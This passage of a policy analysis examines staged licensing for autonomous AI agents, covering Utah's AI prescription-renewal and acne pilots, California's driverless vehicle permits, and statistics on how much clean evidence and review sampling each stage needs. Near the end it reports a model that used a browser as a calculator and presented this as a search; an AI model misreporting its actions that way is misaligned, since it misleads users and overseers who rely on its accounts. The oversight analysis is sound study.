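The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but sets no number for any of them, so an AI that agreed with its reviewers 70 per cent of the time would meet them as well as one that agreed 99 per cent of the time. Read literally, the agreement ends a stage based only on the number of patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the company must demonstrate consistent safety in the first stage before the second begins. The office can enforce that rule because the agreement lets it impose further safeguards. But Doctronic can't know in advance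 what results it must achieve, and outsiders can't check whether it has achieved them.

In the state's defence, there was probably no good evidence in October 2025 of how often two doctors agree about a renewal, so any pass mark would have been a guess. But the office could have measured how often doctors agreed on the first hundred patients and set a pass mark before it saw the rest.

Press reports described the first stage differently. According to Becker's Hospital Review, doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI would handle that class alone. A spokesperson for the Department of Commerce also gave the figure as 250 per class. Schedule C sorts its drugs into nine classes, so doctors would have to review 2,250 prescriptions before the AI could handle every class alone. This rule would also be safer than a single count across all classes,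 because the first 250 prescriptions overall may include many for statins and hardly any for blood thinners.

Accounts of the second stage also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, based partly on interviews with the founders, reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to check every decision for all 1,000 patients.

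The signed text governs both points. It overrides any other written or oral understanding, and only a written amendment can change it. No amendment appears to be public. If one exists, the state should publish it, because checking 10 per cent would cut the number of patients reviewed in the second stage from 1,000 to about 100.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state released results from the first five months, all from the first stage. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

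| The AI's decision | Doctors agreed | Doctors did not |
|---|---|---|
| Renew: 72 | About 66 | 6 or 7, where they wanted more information, such as a lab result |
| Escalate: 28 | About 19 | About 9, which they thought overcautious |

The state also reported a more favourable figure. When the first doctor wanted more information before renewing, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate in 97 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, or about 70 of the 72. The second doctor therefore agreed with the AI in roughly four of the six or seven disputed cases.

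The second review could only raise the agreement rate. No source reports that the 66 cases where the first doctors agreed with the AI also went to a second doctor, who might have objected to some of them. The first doctors' 91 per cent is therefore the better measure of agreement, although it may slightly understate the AI's performance, since doctors also disagree with each other. In *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical board, Utah officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another.

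Measuring how often doctors agree with the AI can also miss errors, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and the AI's questions didn't uncover it, the doctor would probably make the same mistake.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if its AI is promoted. Their judgements may still be sound, and they objected to a fair number of decisions, but relying on a company's own physicians for the main evidence for promotion is a poor arrangement.

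Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and press reports of the results give percentages but not the number of patients. The AI was still in its first stage in about August 2026, seven months after the announcement. Doctronic may have served fewer than 250 patients, the limit for that stage, or the state may have held the AI back or counted patients by drug class. Even 250 patients would be too few to reveal rare errors.

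The evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed cases where its doctors and its AI disagreed, and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

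The state has since begun an independent evaluation, according to its slides and Fierce Healthcare. No results appear to be public as of 5 December 2026. They would be more useful than further figures from the company itself, especially if the evaluators reviewed approved renewals without first seeing the AI's recommendation.

### The medical board asks for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that a doctor must reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions at every refill, and that without this review patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was in use.

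The state refused the next day. It noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that they had acted outside a public meeting. The Utah Department of Commerce said that several medical professionals had vetted the programme before launch, and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The board's role is advisory, so it could not force a suspension. Minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026) record that those present at the board's next meeting voted unanimously to ratify the letter, although two of them explained why they had not signed it.

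The state's answer was sound for the first stage, when the AI could not renew anything without a doctor. But it would no longer hold once that stage ended, and the board's main worry was renewals without a doctor's assessment.

The two sides also compared the AI with different things. The board described how a careful doctor handles a refill. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little individual review, though it admitted that precise national data were limited. It added that a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. If ordinary renewals often get little review, the AI's long list of questions may be an improvement. Nobody seems to have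 measured which description is closer to the truth in Utah, and comparing the AI with ordinary renewals would settle more of this dispute than another agreement rate.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, also wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. In July Public Citizen (2026) published a letter in which 11 organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to push its members to oppose AI renewals until there was a further review. According to minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026), the federation's representatives had told the board in June that the federation's guidance treated AI as a tool to assist clinicians and did not cover autonomous use. At the same meeting, one board member complained that the discussion had begun with how to do this instead of whether to do it. The state and the board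 have since set up a joint working group.

### The dispute over health records

Critics also wanted the AI to have access to patients' medical records. Surescripts can show that a patient collected metformin, a diabetes drug, every month, but not that the patient's kidneys have begun to fail, which may make the drug unsafe. A full record might also show that someone renewing an antidepressant was recently diagnosed with bipolar disorder, or that a hospital decided to stop a drug.

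The May memo set out three options. The state could allow a renewal only if Doctronic had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had agreed to a free video appointment. It could require the company to recommend one or the other and record why patients declined, or it could leave the rules alone. Officials recommended the second option. They argued that the first would shut out many of the people the programme was supposed to help, since 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. They also thought it would add little safety, because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

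That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the same memo proposed laboratory checks for drugs still on the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, would need current lab values on file. They would also answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Together, the proposals set a strict rule for a few risky drugs and a mild one for the rest, which is probably better than applying any of the three options to the whole list.

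The memo also supports the board's complaint about consultation. Several clinical experts had reviewed the drug list before launch and had some medicines removed, but flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, stayed. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards then publicly raised concerns about such drugs, and officials proposed removing flecainide. The state later reported in its slides that one drug, presumably flecainide, had come off the list. Fierce Healthcare puts the total number of drugs on the list at 191.

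Officials found another problem in Doctronic's terms of service. The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but the terms said the company could not be liable for malpractice, denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions, and its slides list changes to the terms among the improvements made. The office would have done better to read the terms before signing the agreement, as step 6 of the application process now provides.

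### Mello's criticisms and a licence for AI clinicians

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, published a careful outside critique in March 2026 but did not want the programme stopped. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes the view that it "deserves thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", given the shortage of doctors in rural areas.

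One criticism was that little evidence existed before launch. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care video appointments. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. These figures are respectable, but they come from urgent care, which deals mostly with new complaints, while a renewal depends on noticing what has changed in someone who has taken the same pill for years.

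According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello also objected that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the findings. The criticism seems to have influenced the state, which has since published some results and begun an evaluation. The state's slides also list Mello as a member of its advisory group on healthcare AI.

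It is still unclear who pays for the AI's mistakes. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not decided whether a company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because no one had yet brought them such a case. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, so there may be money to pay a claim.

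Mello's remaining worry was "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The agreement does little to prevent this. It fixes the drug list, but the company's proposal also promises to keep improving the AI by training it on patients' outcomes, and sets no point at which a changed system must return to an earlier stage. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has already told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because its doctors had found many escalations overcautious. The state said it was in no hurry to see that. If Doctronic makes the change, part of the record from the first stage will come from a more cautious system than the one patients are using.

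Eric Bressman, of the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, argues that AI systems that work like clinicians need a licensing framework with common standards, TechTarget reports. Under his proposal with Bergman, an AI would pass examinations and then practise under supervision for a period, much as a new doctor does. Utah is considering a similar "physician licensure" model, which its slides include among four long-term possibilities. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement.

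An examination's main advantage is that it can deliberately include rare and dangerous cases. An examiner can write fifty versions of a case in which a patient on a blood thinner mentions black stools only in passing. There may be no such case among 250 real patients. Common standards would also mean that each state doesn't have to negotiate its own test with each company.

An AI would need to be examined differently from a doctor. A written examination is poor evidence of how well an AI will take a history from a confused or evasive patient, so simulated conversations would have to make up much of the test. The questions would need to stay secret and change often, or companies could train their systems on them. The AI would also need retesting after major updates, because these could change how it behaves. Examinations would still fit well before Utah's first stage, as an addition to its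 supervised period.

### The position in late 2026

The initial 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. The agreement allowed one extension, which had to be requested at least 30 days before that date and decided by the state before the agreement expired. Neither party seems to have announced whether an extension was granted. If it wasn't, the waiver has lapsed. Neither has announced a move to the second stage, so the system was last known to be in the first stage, in about August.

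Even with a full extra year, the agreement may end before the AI reaches the third stage. If Doctronic needed more than seven months to serve 250 patients, the next 1,000 would take more than 28 months at that pace, so the AI would have to become much more popular to reach that stage in time.

Meanwhile, on 5 October, Utah announced three more clinical programmes with other companies, along with agreements for future tests at Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will help with oversight. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the terms. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults and screen these patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use AI to assign diagnosis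 codes from a questionnaire and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Physical therapists will review the plans at first.

The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI can issue a first prescription. It scores mild to moderate acne from photographs of the face taken at five angles, then chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. In the first stage, two doctors review every prescription before it is issued. In the second, they review every case afterwards, and in the last, they review at least 10 per cent of cases. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second about 500, and that members of the medical board helped to develop the programme. The company's chief medical adviser already wants to extend it to patients as young as 13.

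Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Nolla's has a pass mark. To advance, the AI must agree with its reviewers at least 95 per cent of the time and miss no "hard stop", meaning a patient who isn't eligible for the drug and must go straight to a doctor. This is an improvement because a company can fail, and outsiders can tell if it does. But the percentage means little without a rule for counting disagreements. Doctronic's early renewals would have missed the 95 per cent mark based on the first doctors' reviews, which agreed with the AI 91 per cent of the time, but met it after a second opinion raised agreement to 97 per cent.

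## Staged permits for driverless vehicles in California

California's staged permits for driverless vehicles also set numerical thresholds, based on distance driven rather than the rate of agreement required of Nolla's AI. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before putting them into ordinary service. Heavy trucks, which California had until then barred from driving themselves, need 500,000 miles at each stage.

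California's staged permits predate its 2026 rules. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) reported that companies could obtain permits for driverless testing from 2 April 2018. The 2026 rules add minimum mileages, a written argument for the system's safety and standards for remote staff. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the new rules as the most comprehensive in the country.

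### Three permits

| Permit | Who is in the driver's seat | Miles needed first: light vehicles | Miles needed first: heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained safety driver | None | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Driverless deployment | Nobody | Another 50,000 without one | Another 500,000 without one |

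California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the terms of the first two permits. To get even the first, a company must already have tested its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it wants to use. It must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, whereas Utah's agreement with Doctronic specifies no amount. The safety driver monitors the vehicle live and must be able to take over immediately. Anyone who caused an injury crash in the past three years, or was convicted of driving under the influence in the past ten, cannot do the job.

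A company that wants to expand its driverless testing permit has to test with a safety driver again. Seven changes require a new application: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, different days or hours, a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher, the removal of a restriction such as one on weather, or a different make or model of vehicle. Each application needs an updated safety argument and a further 25,000 miles with a safety driver, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. Inside Global Tech advises companies to allow time for this. The rule is sensible because the company has to collect new evidence under closer supervision before it takes on new conditions.

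New driving software is not among the seven changes. The company must record each vehicle's software version when it applies, but it can replace the software later without driving any further qualifying miles. The DMV had proposed that companies send in a revised safety argument within 10 business days of any material change. It dropped the idea after companies complained about the burden and said they couldn't tell what counted as "material", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV can still ask for the current safety argument, but this is a serious gap. The DMV could have narrowed it by requiring a fixed set of tests for each major release, like the tests for the refund agent.

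### What counts as a mile

A mile counts toward the requirement if the vehicle drives itself on a public road, inside the operating domain the company is applying for, under a valid permit for that stage. Miles driven in simulation, on private tracks or by the safety driver don't count. Vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 miles an hour need only 10,000 miles at each stage. Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required at each stage in other states, if the conditions are comparable and the companies file the same reports.

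The miles must also come from "throughout" the operating domain, which can be very large. A 2025 version of the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* lists one approved area covering all or part of 26 cities around Los Angeles, at all hours and speeds and in any rain or fog. Spread evenly over that area, 50,000 miles is less than 2,000 per city, and very few of those would be in fog. The rules don't set a minimum for night or wet weather, so a reviewer should ask for a breakdown.

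Companies can reach the 50,000-mile threshold for light vehicles fairly quickly. A company with ten cars, each driving itself 100 miles a day, would need 50 days. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports that permit holders together drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025, or about 50,000 miles every two days.

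The DMV reviews a company's record and can refuse a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk". But the rules set no maximum number of crashes or failures, so a company can reach the threshold after driving badly. Doctronic's first stage has much the same weakness.

Knight-Swift, a trucking company, thought the 500,000-mile threshold was too low to compare a driverless truck with a human driver. Kodiak and Stack, which develop self-driving trucks, called the mileage thresholds arbitrary. Aurora, another developer, argued that mileage is a poor guide to safety and that the California DMV should rely on the safety argument instead. The DMV replied that it would not rely on mileage alone. It had based the threshold for light vehicles on data from companies it had already approved for driverless testing, and the threshold for trucks on testing in other states.

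Those sources show how far earlier applicants had driven, not how far a company must drive to show that its vehicles are safe. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* cites research that found it would take hundreds of millions of miles or more to show safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Kodiak's objection therefore had merit, although the company seems to have accepted the result. In Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, Kodiak vice president Daniel Goff praised the finished rules for allowing innovation under strong state oversight.

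### The rest of the application

An applicant for driverless testing also files reports of its crashes, hard-braking events and system failures from the previous year. It must describe the vehicle's fallback, a stable stop that the rules call a "minimal risk condition". It also needs a plan with instructions for police and firefighters on how to approach the vehicle, disable it and get passengers out.

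For deployment, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to report each time a driverless vehicle stopped in a live traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away. The company must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the approved operating domain.

### Reading a safety case

A permit depends mainly on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated operating domain. California's test is whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk" of crashes, death or injury, but the rules set no numerical threshold. The argument must cover equipment faults, such as a broken camera; dangers that arise when everything works as designed, such as a working camera that can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun; the AI itself; cybersecurity; and daily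 operations.

Suppose a company claims that its car will stop for pedestrians at night on streets with a limit of 35 miles an hour. At that speed, a car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop. The company's evidence is that its sensors detect pedestrians in the dark from an average of 60 metres away.

A reviewer shouldn't accept an average detection distance of 60 metres on its own. The car could reach that average while detecting some people, such as those in dark clothes, only at 25 metres, and it would hit them. The reviewer needs to see the worst results as well as the average, and to know whether the tests used the software now in the car. If the permit would cover rain, some of the tests should have taken place in rain. The company should also explain what it did about any tests the car failed. For remote staff, the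 rules rightly require the company to report both the average and the maximum delay on the link to the car.

Safety cases can also mislead because the company that wants the permit writes them. Its engineers will naturally look for evidence that the vehicle is safe, and a hazard that nobody thought of won't appear. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. A company with a long, clean mileage record could make the same mistake.

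California's reviewers face a further difficulty because the applicant files only a "comprehensive description" of its safety case. Waymo, the robotaxi company, objected to the DMV's use of the term "safety case", because a true safety case contains the detailed claims and the evidence for them. It suggested "core safety information documentation" instead. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, made a similar complaint. The DMV kept the term and said that the full evidence might be highly technical and voluminous.

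Waymo was right about the term, though its proposal would not have given reviewers more evidence. Someone reading a summary would probably never learn about the pedestrians detected at 25 metres. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts, and it should routinely do both for a company's first driverless permit.

### Remote staff and the 30-second rule

A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time from another location. Remote drivers need a DMV permit and a driving record as clean as a safety driver's. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or a new goal when it meets a situation it can't manage, such as a blocked street, while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Assistants need a valid driving licence, and training and certification for each type of request they answer.

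The DMV originally wanted permits for assistants as well. It dropped the idea after companies pointed out that assistants don't drive, and it accepted that individual permits would be a burden in a job with high turnover. Dropping it is reasonable as far as driving records go. But an assistant who misreads a camera image can still give a car bad advice, and the state will have to rely on the company's training to prevent that.

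Sidley links the new standards partly to a US Senate hearing where senators heard that staff outside the United States were supporting robotaxis. The rules don't forbid this or specify which country must have issued an assistant's driving licence. They also don't set a minimum number of assistants per vehicle. The company only has to describe how it decides how many it needs.

Since 1 July 2026, companies applying for or renewing permits for light driverless vehicles have had to certify that they can respond quickly to the emergency services. They must have a dedicated telephone line whenever a vehicle is on the road, and someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. A firefighter standing next to the vehicle must be able to reach the same staff just as fast through a voice link. If emergency officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct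 its fleet to leave or avoid it.

The 30-second limit applies to answering calls. Remote staff must also be able to immobilise the vehicle and either move it as an official directs or let the official move it, but the rules set no deadline for moving it. A company could meet the limit while its car blocked a fire engine for ten minutes. The DMV had also proposed requiring companies to state how quickly they would retrieve a stranded vehicle, with how many staff and from where. It dropped the requirement because companies said the answers change with conditions.

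### What companies and cities wanted changed

Much of the argument was about reporting. The old rules made companies report every "disengagement", meaning any time the system stopped driving during a test, including when a safety driver took over as a precaution. Companies said these reports revealed little about safety, and the California DMV agreed. Companies now report only the times when a safety driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. The new figure should be more meaningful, but each company now decides which takeovers were precautionary. If a safety driver prevents a dangerous turn and the company finds no malfunction, it may not report the event to the DMV.

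Waymo also wanted to report far fewer cases of hard braking. Its proposed threshold, a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, could have cut the number of reports by more than 98 per cent. The DMV set the threshold at 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second but, as Waymo had asked, limited the reports to roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more. Companies therefore don't have to report hard braking on slower streets, such as when a car brakes for a child in a 25-mile-an-hour zone.

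The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association put the cost of all the reporting at more than $34 million a year, about five times the DMV's estimate of $6.8 million. Companies still have to report monthly during testing, but those with deployment permits report quarterly.

Some members of the public wanted tougher rules, including a public hearing for any company with more than three accidents. The DMV refused because a fixed count would be too rigid. That was the right decision, since three accidents would be alarming in 50,000 miles but very few in 50 million. Another commenter wanted to merge the stages into a single permit, but the DMV said this would make it harder to adjust the limits to new areas and technology.

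The final rules gave cities less than they asked for. The California City Transportation Initiative, which represents city transport officials, wanted 60 days' notice of a company's proposed operating area before the DMV approved it. Companies must notify local authorities of the roads, dates and hours in their plans, but there is no minimum notice period and cities can't refuse. The DMV also dropped a requirement for truck companies to submit their specific routes. Local officials did gain the power to clear an emergency area, although it comes from a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, and lasts only as long as the emergency.

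### Why a robotaxi needs a second regulator

A company needs approval from two state agencies to run a driverless taxi service. The DMV decides whether the vehicle may be on the road. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates businesses that carry passengers for hire, including limousine firms and Uber, decides whether the company may carry the public and charge for rides. The DMV's rules leave all other licensing requirements in place and forbid charging passengers during testing, although truck companies may earn money from freight.

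The California Public Utilities Commission created two pilot permits in 2018 and two deployment permits in 2020. Each pair had one permit for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without. Companies could carry passengers under any of the four permits, but they could charge fares only under a deployment permit. A company needed the matching DMV permit before it could get one from the commission.

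Waymo's progress shows how the two sets of permits fitted together:

| Date | Regulator | What Waymo could do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2018 | DMV | Test without a driver |
| 30 September 2021 | DMV | Deploy cars with a safety driver |
| 28 February 2022 | Commission | Charge for rides with a safety driver |
| November 2022 | Commission | Give the public free rides without a driver |
| 10 August 2023 | Commission | Charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco |

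Waymo took almost five years to get from its first driverless testing permit to paid driverless rides across San Francisco. It did so under the older rules, so the 50,000-mile thresholds did not apply. The commission approved the last step three to one, over objections from the city's fire and transport officials.

Having two regulators gives the public a second chance to object and lets each regulator specialise. But a city may complain to one about a problem that the other controls. The DMV treats a car that blocks a fire station as a traffic hazard, while the commission considers it when deciding whether to let the service grow.

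Few companies have reached the later stages. According to MOVEMNT's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024*, 31 companies could test with a safety driver when the 2024 test mileage was published. Six could test without one: Apollo, AutoX, Nuro, Waymo, WeRide and Zoox. Three, including Waymo, had permission to deploy. Some of the 31 may never have applied to go further, so the smaller numbers at later stages don't prove that the DMV is strict.

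### Britain and Texas

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a single permit for automated passenger services, which replaces the usual taxi, private hire or bus licence. Ministers can grant it for named areas and for up to five years, but must first consult the emergency services and traffic authorities. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, they also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. A British city can therefore block a robotaxi service, whereas a Californian city can only object. The Act sets no minimum mileage. In June 2025 the government brought forward its target for the first pilot services to spring 2026, and planned to bring the rest of the Act into force in late 2027.

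Texas requires much less than California. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, but companies get it largely by certifying that their vehicles can obey traffic law, stop safely if something fails, and meet requirements for data recording and insurance. Sidley notes that California is the only state to require a specific number of test miles, and that driverless trucking has advanced much further in Texas.

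The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill Congress was considering when California adopted its rules, would stop states from restricting automated driving systems whose manufacturers have developed a safety case. If Congress passed it, California could find it hard to enforce its mileage thresholds, and the quality of the safety case would matter even more.

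## Calculating how much evidence each stage needs

Whether Utah's 250 patients and California's 50,000 miles are enough depends on how rare the feared failure is. An authority can work this out with a short calculation.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. Its chance of completing n cases without a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The authority wants to know how large p could be before such a clean record becomes implausible, which statisticians usually take to mean a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

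If n independent trials show no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 250 renewals | 1.2 per cent |
| 1,250 renewals | 0.24 per cent |
| 50,000 miles | 60 crashes per million miles |
| 500,000 miles | 6 crashes per million miles |

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research institute RAND, put the rate for human drivers at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. A car that meets California's threshold for light vehicles could therefore still crash more than 30 times as often as people do, although its true rate may be far lower than this bound. A car that crashed ten times as often as people do would have a 39 per cent chance of finishing its 50,000 miles without a crash.

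If an authority will tolerate at most E serious errors among the M cases in the next stage, the current stage needs about 3M/E clean cases. By that measure Utah's second stage is a sensible size, because 250 clean renewals are consistent with up to about 12 serious errors among the next 1,000. The third stage has no limit on the number of renewals. At 10,000 a month, an error rate of 0.24 per cent would mean 24 serious errors monthly.

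The n in the formula counts only cases in which the failure could have happened. Nolla's acne AI must not miss any "hard stop" among its first 100 patients. If only five of those patients need a hard stop, n is five, and an AI that misses 45 per cent of hard stops would still catch all five one time in twenty.

A record with failures still counts, but the agent needs more cases to reach the same bound. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

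### Deaths are too rare to count during testing

Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so by the rule of three the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

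That is the easy version, because it assumes that nobody dies. Showing that the cars are actually better takes much longer:

| What the test must show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate below human drivers', if the cars are really 20 per cent better | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

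The second row comes from the formula n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))², where n is the number of miles needed, λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the car's. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a car that is no better than a person to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives a car that is 20 per cent better an 80 per cent chance of passing. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, small improvements take many more miles to prove. A car 5 per cent safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

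Road testing can't cover such distances before deployment. California's permit holders together drive about 9 million test miles a year, so 275 million miles would take them about 30 years. By then, nobody would still be using the software tested in the early miles. The human benchmark would also have changed, as it did when it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A fleet large enough to finish quickly would amount to a deployment, because it would already expose the public to the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

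Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other kinds of tests, along with pilot studies and rules designed to change as people learn more. This is close to arguing for staged licences, although they warn that some uncertainty will remain regardless.

### Counting smaller failures

One way to reduce the miles needed is to count something more common than deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016), a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, suggested counting crashes, since seat belts and air bags will still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. Using RAND's graph, Bishop estimated that this would take about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that this works only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

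An authority can estimate deaths from crash counts only if the ratio between them stays roughly the same, and that ratio may change because a machine may fail in different ways than human drivers do. A car that rarely hits anything but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian would have few crashes, but a large share of them could be fatal.

Near misses are easier to collect for agents under prior review. If a doctor stops a dangerous prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, the authority can count the renewal as a failure even though no patient took the drug. The authority can therefore measure an agent's rate of serious error with the least harm during the first stage, and should be reluctant to end that stage early.

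### What a monthly sample misses

Evidence arrives much more slowly once reviewers see only a sample of decisions. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month and one in 1,000 is a harmful error, it makes ten harmful errors a month. A random 10 per cent sample, the top of Utah's range for its last stage, would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time. A 5 per cent sample would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time.

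Reviewers are more likely to find an error the longer they check, but patients are harmed in the meantime. With a 10 per cent sample, the chance that reviewers have seen no error falls below 5 per cent after three months, when the agent has made 30 harmful errors. With a 5 per cent sample, this takes six months, by which time the agent has made 60.

In risk-weighted sampling, reviewers read a larger share of the cases that are likely to go badly. Suppose 1,000 of the month's decisions involve dangerous drugs and account for eight of the ten errors. The reviewers still read 1,000 cases, but now they read 500 of the dangerous ones and 500 of the other 9,000. The probability that they miss all ten errors is 0.5⁸ × 0.944², or about 0.3 per cent, down from 35 per cent.

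The gain depends on guessing correctly where the errors are. If all ten were among the ordinary drugs, the weighted sample would miss them 56 per cent of the time, more often than a random sample would. A licence should therefore always require some random review of cases that everyone thinks are safe.

Reviewers also need to scale up the errors in a weighted sample separately for each group. Each error in the half drawn from dangerous-drug cases represents two in the month, while each error in the half drawn from ordinary cases represents 18. If reviewers find four errors, all with dangerous drugs, the best estimate is eight for the month. Treating the sample as random would give 40.

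### Simulation, hard cases and earlier evidence

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The company takes real conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. After release, it checks the forecast against real use. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to be useful.

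*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. It examines 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold after release. Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a test built from difficult prompts. But on GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its worst forecast was 21 times too low, for how often the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

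Replay is still useful for checking an update, as with the refund agent, but its forecasts can be 21 times too low, so they shouldn't count as much as supervised operation.

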